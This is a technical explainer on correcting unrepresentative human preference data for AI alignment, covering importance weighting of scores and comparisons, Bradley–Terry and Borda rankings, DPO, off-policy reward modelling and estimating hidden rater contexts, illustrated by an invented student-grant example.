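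If low-income students gave only 2% of the ratings, flattening would do more harm.

| Weights | Low-income share after weighting | Mean preference for the information | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 2% | −0.92 | 1,000 |
| Square root | 12.5% | −0.50 | 640 |
| Clipped at 10 | 28.6% | +0.14 | 217 |
| Full | 50% | +1.00 | 78 |

The square-root weights would lead to the wrong choice, and the result would look reliable because −0.50 is about four standard errors below zero. The full weights are better here despite their small effective sample size. Square-root weights would have a lower mean squared error only if the two groups' preferences differed by less than about 0.85 points, and here they differ by 4. Flattening the weights is therefore most useful when the groups have similar preferences, but correcting the mix also matters least in that case.

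Clipping group weights at a percentile can remove the correction entirely. A common type of rule clips at the 90th percentile of the weights. When 98% of the ratings have a weight of 0.51, the 90th percentile is also 0.51, so this rule lowers the larger weights to 0.51 and all ratings count equally.

### Choosing how much to correct

In 2007, Masashi Sugiyama and colleagues proposed *importance-weighted cross-validation* for choosing λ. The developer splits the ratings into, say, five parts. For each candidate λ, they fit the model to four parts with flattened weights and measure its error on the fifth with full weights, repeating this until each part has been used for testing. They choose the λ with the lowest average error. The full weights match the test to the deployment mix, but they make the test noisy when it is needed most. With 20 low-income ratings, each part contains about four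 of them, and those four carry half the weight.

Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026), in *Handling covariate shift by model averaging*, fit a linear model at each of 11 values of λ from 0 to 1 and average the fits instead of picking a single λ. They set the proportions by minimising the distance between the averaged predictions and those of the fully weighted model, plus a penalty for noise. The fully weighted model serves as the reference because it is fitted for the right target, and the penalty shifts the average towards steadier fits when the extra correction isn't worth its variance.

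They tested the method on US birth records, predicting babies' weights in 2024 from small samples of births in 2016. The table shows how much each method's squared error exceeded the best method's in each repetition, in hundredths of a square kilogram.

| Method | 50 births | 200 births |
|---|---|---|
| Average over values of λ | 1.03 | 0.05 |
| λ chosen by weighted cross-validation | 1.10 | 0.07 |
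| No weights | 1.12 | 0.09 |
| Weights clipped at the 90th percentile | 1.42 | 0.10 |
| Full weights | 1.42 | 0.10 |

Full weights did worse than no weights at each of the four sample sizes tested. In simulations, leaving out the weights worked well when samples were small and outcomes noisy, but stronger correction worked better as the noise fell.

These results do not apply directly to hidden contexts. Zhang and colleagues had to estimate the weights from the mothers' recorded characteristics, which adds error that known group shares would avoid. Their model also received those characteristics as inputs, which makes weights much less necessary.

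### Observed inputs and hidden contexts

Shimodaira's 2000 paper, the source of the weighted loss described earlier, also explains when weights are unnecessary. A model is *misspecified* if no setting of its parameters reproduces the true relation between inputs and outcomes. Suppose that answers become more useful up to a length of one page and less useful after that, but the model can fit only a straight line. The line must be wrong for some lengths, and the weights determine which ones. If most users receive short answers, weighting makes the line more accurate for short answers and less accurate for long ones.

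A model that can fit the true curve will learn it from any mix of short and long answers, given enough ratings of each. Weighting by length then only adds variance. Shimodaira showed that the unweighted fit is best for such a model in large samples. Zhang and colleagues similarly prove that, for least squares, no blend of weighted fits has a lower expected error than the unweighted fit. *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (2026) finds, in the same model, both bias from ignoring a shift that matters and extra error from correcting one that doesn't.

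A hidden context is different because the curve depends on the mix of contexts. In the grant example, even a perfectly flexible model that sees only the request and the answer will learn 4.8 instead of 6. Weights on hidden contexts are therefore necessary for a model of any size.

This suggests a way to save precision. The full weight for a request x from context z is the product of two ratios:

Q(x,z)/P(x,z) = [Q(x)/P(x)] × [Q(z | x)/P(z | x)].

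The left-hand ratio corrects for how often each request occurs, which is unnecessary for a flexible model. The right-hand ratio corrects for the mix of people behind each request, and using it alone usually gives less extreme weights.

### Weights in large neural networks

Large networks can fit their training data so closely that weights stop affecting their predictions. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained networks to distinguish 5,000 photographs of cats from 5,000 of dogs, with weights that favoured one animal by up to 256 to 1. The weights changed the networks' predictions early in training, but after 1,000 passes through the data, how often a network answered "dog" had no clear relation to the weights. They saw the same pattern when they fine-tuned the language model BERT to recognise paraphrases. A small replication, *Understand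 the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), had broadly similar results.

Weights matter when a model has to trade errors on some examples against errors on others, which a network that classifies every training example correctly doesn't have to do. With the usual logarithmic losses, further training moves a linear classifier's boundary towards the position that leaves the widest gap between the two classes. Giving an example a weight of 3 is like including it three times, which doesn't change that position because it depends only on where the examples lie. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) develops the theory and extends it to deep networks.

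Byrd and Lipton restored part of the weights' effect with L2 regularization, which penalises large parameters, but the strength of the correction then depended on the size of the penalty as well as on the weights. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (Wang, Chatterji and colleagues, 2021) attributes the weights' loss of effect to the shape of the loss function instead of the size of the network. Logarithmic losses shrink exponentially as a prediction becomes more confident. When the researchers used losses that shrink more slowly, the weights kept their effect, and test accuracy was up to 9% higher than with the weighted standard loss.

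All these experiments gave each example one label, but ratings often conflict, and then weights can have a lasting effect. Suppose 100 students say whether the same answer is useful, and 20 low-income students say yes while 80 high-income students say no. The network receives identical inputs, so it has to produce one probability for all of them. The weighted loss is smallest when this probability equals the weighted share of students who said yes, which is 20% with equal weights and 50% with full weights. More training or extra parameters can't remove this difference. The earlier simulation with copied annotations fits this reasoning, because each tweet had several conflicting annotations and copying some of them changed the model's probabilities.

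If each item has only one rating, the original problem returns. Suppose five students send slightly different requests about fees, and each rates one answer that mentions the grant. One low-income student scores it 8 and four high-income students score it 4. A large network can reproduce all five scores exactly, so its squared error is zero whatever the weights are. Its prediction for a sixth request depends on how it interpolates between the five, and may be close to the unweighted average of 4.8.

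Many preference data sets are of this kind. PRISM's participants wrote their own prompts, for example, so few of its items have more than one rater. But weights take time to lose their effect, and developers usually fine-tune language models for only a few passes through the data. The sortition experiment trained its all-rater models for two passes, while Byrd and Lipton used 1,000. Weights probably still have some effect after so few passes, although there seems to be no published experiment directly comparing single and conflicting ratings.

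Other evidence suggests that weights can be a weak tool in language models. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) reports that, in four open-weight models, rewriting the responses in selected influential training examples changed behaviour more strongly and more persistently than reweighting the same examples. The study tested behaviours such as refusing unsafe requests, so the result may not hold for subtler preferences.

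A developer can check whether the weights have an effect by training the model with and without them and comparing its predictions on new items. If the predictions barely differ even though the groups' ratings do, stopping training earlier or collecting several ratings per item may help. Predicting each group's ratings separately and then averaging the predictions by the target shares is more reliable, because the shares are applied to the model's outputs, where further training cannot cancel their effect.

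### How much demographics explain

Developers most often record demographics, and these usually explain only a small part of why people rate the same item differently.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, measured how much raters' socio-demographic characteristics explain differences in their labels. They used three data sets in which many people judged whether texts were offensive or conversations unsafe. No single characteristic explained more than 6.2% of the variation in labels for the same item, and in two of the data sets the maximums were 1.7% and 2.6%. Two people from the same group were at most 3.1 percentage points more likely to agree than two people from different groups, while overall agreement was between 63% and 71%.

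A more detailed profile of raters explains more of the variance in their ratings. In *iNews*, Hu and Collier (2025) asked 291 people in the UK how strongly 2,899 news posts affected them emotionally. Together, 47 variables about these people explained 15.2% of the variance in the ratings, slightly more than the posts themselves did (13.1%). But many of the variables described personality, emotional reactivity or trust in particular news outlets. A census doesn't record these, so a developer would have no target shares for them. With 47 variables and only 291 people, chance alone could also account for roughly 3 of the 15 percentage points.

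Some apparent effects of demographics depend on the statistical method. *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (Pei and Jurgens, 2023) collected 13,036 ratings of how offensive Reddit comments were, on a five-point scale. Black raters scored the same comments 0.18 points higher than Asian raters, and people aged 60 to 64 scored them 0.31 points higher than the youngest group, both statistically significant differences. However, the ratings came from only 262 people, and the analysis did not account for each person's general tendency to give high or low scores. *Who and What?* (Maurer, Linde and Lapesa, 2026) reanalysed the data, accounting for this tendency, and found that no characteristic had a clear effect of its own. Its method pushes small effects towards zero, so some may still exist.

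Two interactions between rater traits and text features remained. The number of hateful words in a comment affected older raters' scores more than younger raters', and men and women responded differently to comments that named people. These interactions matter more for choosing between answers than a general difference in severity does, because they can change how a group ranks the answers.

Demographics add even less once a model accounts for individual raters. In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) trained a model on the toxicity ratings of 5,002 people, with a separate component for each person. They then added components for groups based on gender, age, education or sexual orientation. Predictions were no better than with randomly assigned groups.

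Studies of what people want from AI have found clearer differences. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, the 23,404-person comparison of language models, one Mistral model ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 or over. In the UK, it ranked second in the younger group and tenth in the older. The researchers work for Prolific, which recruits study participants and so has a commercial interest in such findings, but the sample was large and they have published the data. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) found that people with graduate degrees asked for truthfulness and prudence more often, and politeness less often. Gender and cultural region also predicted some of what people asked for.

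These findings are compatible because averaging makes group differences easier to see. Averaging n people's ratings divides the variance from individual quirks by n but leaves differences between groups unchanged. When Wang and colleagues gave trained models the raters' demographics to reason about, the models predicted individual labels no better, but their squared error in predicting the share of all raters who objected to a text fell from 0.120 to 0.075.

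If two equally large groups account for a fraction R² of the variance σ², their means differ by 2σ√R². For the highest figure above, 6.2%, a shift of 30 percentage points in the groups' shares would move the overall mean by 0.15 standard deviations. For 1.7%, the same shift would move it by 0.08 standard deviations, so it could change only close choices.

Accurate target shares can't make up for poor estimates of what each group wants. In *Demographic Pluralism*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) had language models simulate the opinions of demographic groups and combined the results to predict survey answers. Giving each group equal weight worked better overall than weighting by population share. The simulations were less accurate for larger groups, so weighting by population share gave more influence to the less accurate estimates.

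### Evidence from experiments at many sites

In *Beyond Reweighting*, Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024) tested whether adjusting for recorded characteristics makes a result from one population fit another. They used 680 studies from two projects in which laboratories at 65 sites around the world repeated the same experiments. For each pair of sites, they adjusted the result at one for differences in characteristics such as age, gender, education, income and political ideology, and used it to predict the result at the other. They also calculated intervals that should have contained the actual result 95% of the time.

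The adjusted intervals contained the actual result less often than they were designed to. In some cases they did worse than intervals that ignored the differences between sites, because the adjustment made the predictions look more certain than they were. The adjusted estimates were not reliably closer to the actual results either. Jin and colleagues do not report what percentage of the difference the adjustment explained, but they cite a 2023 analysis of welfare-to-work experiments in which changes in recorded characteristics accounted for less than 10% of the discrepancies between sites.

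They also found that the unexplained shift was often smaller than the shift in recorded characteristics when each was measured in standard deviations. The unexplained shift can still have the larger effect, because a large shift in a characteristic matters little if the outcome hardly depends on it. Suppose that recorded characteristics make an outcome vary with a standard deviation of 0.2 points, and everything else with a standard deviation of 1 point. If the recorded part shifts by 0.5 standard deviations and the rest by 0.3, the recorded part changes the mean by 0.1 points and the rest changes it by 0.3 points, three times as much.

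The size of the recorded shift can therefore roughly indicate how much remains unexplained, which helps in setting bounds. But this pattern comes from laboratories that were trying to copy one another's procedures, and Jin and colleagues warn that it may not hold when recruitment changes, for instance from university students to middle-aged people. A developer who pays online workers to rate answers meant for the general public makes this kind of change, so matching the two groups on age and education may leave even more unexplained.

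### What to report and when to collect new ratings

A weighted result is much easier to judge if the developer reports a few other figures with it:

- the unweighted mean and the mean for each group
- the number of raters in each group, for each answer
- the largest weight and the effective sample size
- the result at several values of λ
- for a trained model, how much its predictions change without the weights

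Comparing results at several values of λ shows how much the choice depends on the correction. Including the grant information is the better choice at any λ above 0.21 if low-income students gave 20% of the ratings, but only above 0.72 if they gave 2%. A developer whose choice relies on nearly the full correction of a few people's ratings should seek ratings from more people in that group.

New ratings are necessary if a context is missing and could plausibly reverse the choice. They are also worth collecting when the weighted mean is within about two standard errors of zero, or when raters probably differ from users in ways nobody recorded. If the choice is the same in every group, more ratings would add little.

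Recruiting from the underrepresented group raises the effective sample size far more efficiently than recruiting in the old proportions. In a sample of 20 low-income and 980 high-income student raters, adding 80 low-income students would raise the effective sample size from 78 to 363. Reaching 363 by recruiting in the old proportions would take about 3,600 additional students.

If the developer can reach actual users, a small random sample of them may be better still. With the variation assumed above, 100 randomly chosen users who rated both answers would give a standard error of 0.36, almost as good as the 0.34 from weighting 1,000 ratings when 2% come from low-income students. This estimate would not require weights or the assumption that raters and users with the same income have the same preferences, though it would still depend on who agreed to answer.

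## Reweighting comparisons instead of scores

Most preference data consist of comparisons between two answers. A developer can weight comparisons by the rater's group as easily as scores, but a model fitted to weighted comparisons estimates a different kind of average. In the invented grant example, that model can make the wrong choice even if every weight is correct.

### The Bradley–Terry model

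Reward models usually learn from comparisons through the *Bradley–Terry model*, and so does DPO. The model gives each alternative a number s(a) and assumes that raters prefer a to b with probability

σ(s(a) − s(b)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

Two alternatives with equal numbers each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of 1 raises the leader's chance to 73%, and a lead of 3 raises it to 95%. Training adjusts the numbers to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

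The model treats disagreement as random error around utilities that everyone shares. If hidden context causes the disagreement, there may be no set of utilities that fits every pair. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted utilities then rank alternatives by their *Borda score*, the average probability that raters prefer an alternative to another drawn from the comparison set.

Halpern and colleagues give a short proof. Let p(a,b) be the probability that a randomly chosen rater prefers a to b, and let D(b) be the share of b among the answers that raters compare. With unlimited data and a separate number for each alternative, the derivative of the loss with respect to s(a) is zero when

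Σ_b D(b) · σ(s(a) − s(b)) = Σ_b D(b) · p(a,b).

The right-hand side is a's Borda score, and the left-hand side is the model's prediction of it. The fit therefore gets each alternative's average success right, though it may be wrong about particular pairs. The left-hand side equals f(s(a)), where f(t) = Σ_b D(b) · σ(t − s(b)). This function is the same for every alternative and increases with t, so the alternative with the higher Borda score must have the higher s.

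Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) show in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that DPO produces the same ranking. In DPO, the ratio of the trained model's probability for an answer to the original model's probability plays the role of s(a).

Real reward models use the same parameters for all answers, so the result can fail to hold for them. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a linear reward model can rank one answer below another even when every rater prefers the first.

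### What reweighting recovers

A Borda score depends on how often raters place an answer above others, not how far above. With only two answers, the one most raters prefer wins. The table compares Borda scores with mean utility in the grant example, assuming students always pick the answer they would score higher.

| Low-income share | Mean advantage of the grant information | Students who prefer it | Choice from scores | Choice from comparisons |
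|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −0.2 | 20% | Omit | Omit |
| 40% | +0.6 | 40% | Include | Omit |
| 50% | +1.0 | 50% | Include | Tie |
| 60% | +1.4 | 60% | Include | Include |

Importance weights work on comparisons just as they do on scores. Let O(a,b,z) be 1 if a rater in context z prefers a and 0 if the rater prefers b. Then

E_P[w(z) · O(a,b,z)] = E_Q[O(a,b,z)],

so the weighted data contain the preferences of the people served, and the fit recovers the Borda ranking under the deployment mix. Suppose that 40% of the students served have low incomes. Their comparisons get a weight of 0.4/0.2 = 2, which raises the share preferring the information from 20% to 40%. A perfectly reweighted model still omits it, at a cost of 0.6 points per student. With scores, the choice changes at a low-income share of 25%, and with comparisons only at 50%.

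The developer also has to apply the weights to individual judgments. According to Halpern and colleagues, many developers reduce the labels for each pair to a majority vote before training. In the grant example, that would discard the judgments of the 20% who prefer the information, and reweighting the remaining label could not recover them.

The Borda ranking and the mean-utility ranking agree if the deviations from each alternative's mean are independent and have the same distribution for every alternative. (Siththaranjan and colleagues also require that differences between these deviations can be close to zero.) An alternative with a higher mean then does better against every rival. Random errors of judgment often meet these conditions, but the effect of income in the grant example does not, because scores for the answer with the information vary between 8 and 4 while every student gives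 the other answer a 5.

Inconsistent raters can bring the two rankings closer together. Suppose each student follows the Bradley–Terry model with their own utilities. Low-income students then pick the information σ(3) = 95% of the time, and high-income students pick it σ(−1) = 27% of the time. If 40% of students are low-income, the information wins 54% of the comparisons. It wins a majority once the low-income share passes 34%, instead of 50%. The threshold is lower because people make more mistakes when they care less, so the frequency of their mistakes is evidence of how strong their preferences are. But the developer seldom knows how inconsistent the raters are, so they can't tell where between 25% and 50% the threshold lies.

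Whether the Borda ranking is worse than a ranking by mean utility depends on what the developer wants. Mean utility protects a minority with a lot at stake, but it also gives the most influence to people with extreme preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to them could be dangerous.

### Why comparisons cannot identify mean utility

A different algorithm would not solve the problem. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that even unlimited anonymous comparisons cannot in general determine which alternative has the higher mean utility. Their proof uses two populations, which can be described with the grant example's own numbers:

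- Half of the students prefer the information by 3 points and half prefer to omit it by 1 point, so the mean is +1.
- Half prefer the information by 1 point and half prefer to omit it by 3 points, so the mean is −1.

In both populations, the information wins exactly half of the comparisons, so an algorithm receives the same data from each. It must therefore return the same answer for both, which is wrong for one population.

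The difficulty remains when raters are inconsistent. If every rater picks an answer 67% of the time, the Bradley–Terry model implies a mean advantage of 0.71. If half of the raters pick it 97% of the time and half pick it 37% of the time, the overall rate is still 67%, but the mean advantage is 1.47. Halpern and colleagues explain that such pairs of populations exist whenever the probability of a choice is not a linear function of the difference in utility.

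Shirali and colleagues prove a related result by making preferences stronger but rarer. Multiplying everyone's utilities by 100 and then replacing 99% of the people with others who are indifferent leaves the mean utilities the same, but turns almost all the comparisons into coin flips. Since the factor can be arbitrarily large, no fixed amount of data is enough to find the better answer reliably.

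Halpern and colleagues also report how much utility can be lost this way in the worst case. Let utilities lie between 0 and 1, and let η measure how sharply raters' choices respond to differences in utility. For large η, the best possible mean utility can be at least about η times that of the Borda winner. The best method that uses one comparison per rater reduces this factor to about η/2. The possible loss is therefore larger when raters are more consistent, although developers would normally want consistent raters. Typical losses may be much smaller than these bounds, which are for the most unfavourable populations.

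### The second mix: which answers raters compare

Comparison data also contain a mix of alternatives, which is the distribution D in the proof above. Changing this mix can change an answer's Borda score but not its mean utility.

Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example with three answers, A, B and C, whose mean utilities are 6, 2.8 and 2. A beats B in 60% of comparisons and C in 60%, while B beats C in 90%. Let C make up a share t of the answers that raters see, with A and B sharing the rest equally. A's Borda score then exceeds B's by

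0.1 − 0.4t.

If C's share is above 25%, B ranks first, although A has the higher mean utility and beats both B and C by majority. This happens even when all three answers are equally common. B gains from being compared with C often, and weighting rater groups does not correct for this.

Shirali and colleagues found that such reversals are possible with realistic preferences. They estimated utilities for the answer options in 1,519 Pew survey questions and calculated Borda rankings for different mixes of options. By changing the mix, they could change the ranking in 306 questions (20%) and the top option in 136. In half of the 306, a total variation distance of less than 0.23 from an equal mix was enough. The respondents had not compared the options in pairs, so the percentages depend on the model used to estimate their utilities.

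Language models make this problem more likely because they often produce many versions of the same answer. A ranks first when C's share is 20%, but if paraphrases of C raise that share to 40%, B ranks first. Halpern and colleagues describe weighting each answer for uniqueness, based on how much of the space of possible answers lies closer to it than to any other candidate. The weight of a comparison is the product of its two answers' weights. Near-duplicates then share their influence, but the weights depend on the similarity measure the developer chooses.

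### Off-policy corrected reward modelling

The mix of answers also changes as the language model is trained. The reward model usually learns from comparisons of the initial language model's answers, so over time it scores text increasingly unlike its own training data. Its scores can keep rising while the answers get worse.

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, correct for this shift with importance weights. Let π₁(a | x) be the probability that the initial model gives answer a to request x, and π(a | x) the probability under the current model. The weight of a comparison between a and b is

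[π(a | x) · π(b | x)] / [π₁(a | x) · π₁(b | x)].

If the current model is twice as likely as the initial one to produce each of the two answers in a comparison, the comparison gets a weight of 4. The full ratio also includes the frequency of the request and the probability that raters prefer the winning answer, but both cancel because the method assumes they have not changed. The method therefore corrects the mix of answers but not the mix of raters. If the raters are also unrepresentative, the developer can multiply each comparison's weight by the weight of the rater's group, provided that each group compared answers drawn in the same way.

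Ackermann and colleagues trained a language model until it had generated 100,000 answers, reweighted the original comparisons, refitted the reward model to them, and continued training. No round needed new labels. They also changed the penalty that keeps the language model close to a reference model, using the language model from the end of the previous round as the new reference.

In a summarisation task, the one-billion-parameter model Pythia beat reference summaries 73.6% of the time after three rounds, compared with 62.9% under standard training. The somewhat larger Qwen 2.5 won 89.6% of the time, compared with 80.5%. Gains on a chatbot task were only about three percentage points. A large reward model was used instead of human raters for both the training labels and the evaluation. In another test, which used GPT-4.1 nano for both, the win rate rose from 57.0% to 70.4%.

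The weights may account for only a small part of the gain. Ackermann and colleagues tested the components separately on Pythia, with one run per version.

| Training method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Standard | 59.6% |
| New penalty reference, no weights | 67.5% |
| Full method, two rounds | 68.6% |
| Full method, three rounds | 71.7% |

Changing the reference alone produced 7.9 of the 12.1 percentage points. The researchers also raised the weights to the power 0.001, which shrinks a ratio of one million to 1.014. Probabilities of whole answers can differ by far larger factors, so some correction remained, but much less than the theory requires.

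The method requires the probability that the original model gave to each answer. Developers have this if they generated the answers with a known model. They usually lack it for comparisons that other people collected, or for answers that came from several commercial chatbots or were written by people. A language model gives every possible answer some positive probability, so the formula never divides by zero. But the data may contain no examples of the kinds of answers that the original model almost never produced, which leaves nothing to weight.

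Ackermann and colleagues justify the weights by misspecification, since the reward model cannot match human judgment everywhere. Hidden context is another reason to use them, because when raters disagree, even a perfectly flexible Bradley–Terry model gives scores that depend on which answers the raters compared.

### Models that take both answers as input

A developer can avoid this dependence by training a *pairwise preference model*, which receives two answers together and predicts how likely raters are to prefer the first. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) show in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* that the ideal pairwise model does not depend on how often each answer appears in the data. For each pair of answers a and b, it predicts p(a,b), the probability that a random person prefers a to b. Showing raters a pair more often makes the estimate more precise but does not change p(a,b)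 itself. With limited data or an imperfect model, predictions may still be worse for rare pairs.

But the random person comes from the rating mix. In the grant example, an ideal pairwise model predicts that 20% of students prefer the information, no matter how the developer sampled the answers. The actual share among the students served is 50%, so the developer still needs group weights.

Munos and colleagues use the pairwise model to train a language model whose answers win at least half the time, on average, against those of any competitor. In the three-answer example, this method chooses A whatever C's share is, because A beats both other answers. It still doesn't account for how strong preferences are, so at a low-income share of 40% it would omit the grant information.

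They also argue that their method is less sensitive to the mix of people. In their example, the preferences of three types of people form a cycle in which most people prefer the second answer to the first, the third to the second, and the first to the third. If the types are equally common, the method gives each answer a probability of one third. If the first type's share falls to 30%, the probabilities become 35%, 35% and 30%, whereas maximising a Bradley–Terry reward would always select the first answer. But this gradual change depends on the cycle. With only two answers and consistent raters, the method switches completely from one answer to the other when the majority changes.

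### Comparisons from known user types

Recovering mean utility from comparisons requires some information about who made them. Shirali and colleagues study how much is enough. They divide people into *user types*, each with its own utilities, and aim to recover the mean utility across types.

The least demanding version needs only two judgments from the same person, whose type can remain unknown. Let d be a person's difference in utility between two answers and d̄ its mean. Ordinary DPO in effect treats the average choice probability as σ(d̄). A better approximation includes the variance of d:

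E[σ(d)] ≈ σ(d̄) + ½ · σ″(d̄) · Var(d),

where σ″ is the second derivative of σ. Take the grant example at equal shares, with students who choose according to the Bradley–Terry model. The information wins 61% of comparisons. Without the variance term, the formula gives 73%, and with it 55%, which halves the error.

Two judgments from the same person can reveal this variance, but anonymous comparisons cannot, as in the earlier test for lasting disagreement. In a simulation with three types, ordinary DPO favoured compromise answers, while the corrected version favoured the answers with the highest mean utility. The correction is approximate and is least accurate when preferences vary widely.

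With one judgment of every pair from every type, an exact method exists. It keeps only the pairs on which all types agree. If type i prefers a to b by d_i, the odds that a unanimous group chose a instead of b are

Π_i σ(d_i) / Π_i σ(−d_i) = e^(Σ_i d_i),

so the logarithm of the odds is the sum of the types' utility differences. For one low-income and one high-income student, the probability that both choose the information is 0.953 × 0.269 = 0.256, and the probability that both reject it is 0.047 × 0.731 = 0.035. The odds are about 7.4, or e², which gives a sum of 2 and the correct mean of 1.

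But these two students agree only 29% of the time, so the method discards 71% of the pairs. With ten types that are all nearly undecided, it would discard 99.8%. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types, any loss function that trains the language model directly and yields the right answer with unlimited data must ignore every pair on which the types disagree. A developer who wants to use all the data must give up either direct training or the guarantee of reaching the right answer with unlimited data.

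The researchers tested the exact method by fine-tuning Llama-3-8B on chatbot answers, with three simulated types that preferred long, short and medium-length text. Compared with ordinary training, agreement with the true mean ranking rose from 89.6% to 93.9% for reward models and from 67.4% to 71.7% for DPO. The experiment avoided the method's main cost, which is paying human raters for discarded judgments, because the researchers could keep drawing simulated judgments for each pair until the types agreed.

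A more practical solution is to train a separate reward model for each type, average their scores, and use the averages to relabel the comparisons before running DPO. This uses every judgment, and the developer can weight each type by its share in deployment. It is the comparison version of predicting by group and then averaging. It requires enough data for each type, and it takes more training and storage.

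All these methods infer the strength of preferences from the consistency of choices. If low-income students pick the information 95% of the time, the Bradley–Terry model gives it a score advantage of about 3 for them. A group that cares only slightly but never makes mistakes would appear to have very strong preferences and have too much influence on the mean.

### Choosing what to ask raters

Scores are the most direct choice when a minority may have much more at stake than the majority, because reweighting them recovers mean utility. But they depend on people using the scale in the same way, and some raters may exaggerate to gain influence.

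Comparisons don't use a rating scale, so a rater's general harshness cancels out. They suit decisions in which each person's preference should count equally, or in which people differ little in how much they care. However, they don't measure how strongly a rater prefers an answer, and the results depend on which answers are compared with each other. A rater can also manipulate the results by voting for worse answers over a strong rival to their favorite, which lowers the rival's Borda score.

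Collecting several judgments from each rater can recover some of the missing information. Halpern and colleagues describe proofs that, under certain assumptions about the structure of utilities, two comparisons per person are enough to identify the distribution of types. Asking raters to choose the best of three answers can provide similar information, and the time they take to decide may indicate how strongly they feel. With a fixed budget, however, more judgments from each rater mean fewer raters, which is a serious problem if a small group is already underrepresented.

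A developer can combine these methods by collecting comparisons from everyone and also asking a random subset of each group to score both answers. If the weighted scores and the weighted comparisons favour different answers, as they would at a low-income share of 40%, the developer has to decide whether a strong preference should count for more than a mild one.

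## Correcting for a context that was not recorded

To reweight ratings, a developer needs the context of each rating and the share of each context in deployment. Developers often lack one or both. For example, a company may ask its raters about their income but be unable or unwilling to ask its users. In *Adapting to Latent Subgroup Shifts via Concepts and Proxies*, Alabdulmohsin, Chiou and colleagues (2022) note that this can easily happen with sensitive demographic categories. They show how a developer can then correct for a change in the mix of contexts using only the users' requests. They mainly study the harder case, which they call *latent subgroup shift*, in which nobody recorded the raters' context either.

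### When only the raters' context is known

Let y be the rating that a person gives to a particular answer. The developer wants Q(y | x), the distribution of ratings that users with request x would give. Dividing the users by context gives

Q(y | x) = Σ_z Q(y | x,z) · Q(z | x).

As with group weights, the developer has to assume that users in each context rate answers as the raters did, so that Q(y | x,z) = P(y | x,z), and send the same mix of requests, so that Q(x | z) = P(x | z). By Bayes' rule,

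Q(z | x) = P(x | z) · Q(z)/Q(x) = P(z | x) · [Q(z)/P(z)] · [P(x)/Q(x)].

The last ratio is the same for every context, so it only rescales the result. Therefore

Q(y | x) ∝ Σ_z P(y | x,z) · P(z | x) · Q(z)/P(z),

where ∝ means that the developer divides by a constant to make the probabilities add up to 1. For mean utilities, this becomes

E_Q[u | x] = Σ_z P(z | x) · w(z) · u(x,a,z) / Σ_z P(z | x) · w(z).

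The rating data supply everything except the deployment shares Q(z) in the weights w(z) = Q(z)/P(z). The developer can estimate these shares from the requests, because the frequency of any request among users is an average of its frequencies in the different contexts:

Q(x) = Σ_z P(x | z) · Q(z).

This is one linear equation for each kind of request. In the invented grant example, suppose that 60% of low-income raters mention money in their requests and 10% of high-income raters do. If 35% of users mention money, the low-income share q of the users satisfies

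0.6q + 0.1(1 − q) = 0.35,

so q = 0.5. The weights are then 2.5 and 0.625, as they were when the developer knew the users' incomes.

| | Requests that mention money | Requests that do not |
|---|---|---|
| Low-income share among raters | 60% | 10% |
| Mean advantage of the grant information among raters | +1.4 | −0.6 |
| Low-income share among users | 86% | 31% |
| Mean advantage among users | +2.43 | +0.23 |

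For requests that don't mention money, the weighted shares are 0.1 × 2.5 = 0.25 and 0.9 × 0.625 = 0.5625. The low-income share is therefore 0.25/0.8125, or 31%, and the mean advantage of the information rises from −0.6 to +0.23. Including it is now the better choice for these users. They are 65% of all users, so the correction adds 0.65 × 0.23 = 0.15 points per user.

Correcting for covariate shift alone would miss this. The developer would weight each rating by the frequency of that kind of request in deployment divided by its frequency in the rating data, which gives 0.35/0.20 = 1.75 for requests that mention money and 0.65/0.80 = 0.81 for the others. But all ratings for requests that don't mention money would get the same weight, so their mean would stay at −0.6. If the assistant had to follow one rule for everyone, the developer would use these weights to estimate the information's overall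 advantage at +0.1 instead of +1.0.

If the mix changes again, the developer only has to estimate new weights, without retraining the models of each group's ratings.

### Estimating the mix from a classifier's predictions

Real requests are too varied to count one by one. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) counts a classifier's predictions instead, to measure changes in the frequency of a label, such as a diagnosis. In the paper's example, a classifier predicts pneumonia for about 0.1% of chest X-rays for months, then for 5% of them one week in January. If the disease still looks the same on an X-ray, the classifier's known error rates can be used to calculate how many patients really have it.

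To apply this to hidden context, the developer trains a classifier to predict raters' incomes from their requests. The developer then measures how often the classifier predicts "low-income" for each group of raters and for the users. These three rates replace the 60%, 10% and 35% above. The classifier can be biased or inaccurate, as long as it predicts "low-income" at different rates for the two groups of raters, so that the equations have a single solution. Lipton and colleagues also derive a test for whether the mix has changed. Under their assumptions, the distribution of predictions changes if and only if the mix does.

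Reducing each prediction to a single label discards information, since a request that is 51% likely to come from a low-income student counts the same as one that is 99% likely to. Garg, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation*, analyse a method that keeps the probabilities. It chooses the weights that maximise the average of

log Σ_z P(z | x) · w(z)

over the users' requests. In their experiments its squared error was as little as a half to a tenth of that of the method based on labels. However, the probabilities must be *calibrated*: among requests that the classifier considers 30% likely to come from low-income students, 30% should really do so. Neural networks often need a separate adjustment to achieve this.

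Both methods can fail badly if people in the same context start sending different requests. Suppose the low-income share is still 20%, but colleges have raised their fees and every student is 15 percentage points more likely to mention money. The share of users who mention it is then 0.2 × 75% + 0.8 × 25% = 35%, the same as before. The developer would estimate a low-income share of 50% and start giving the grant information to students who mostly don't want it.

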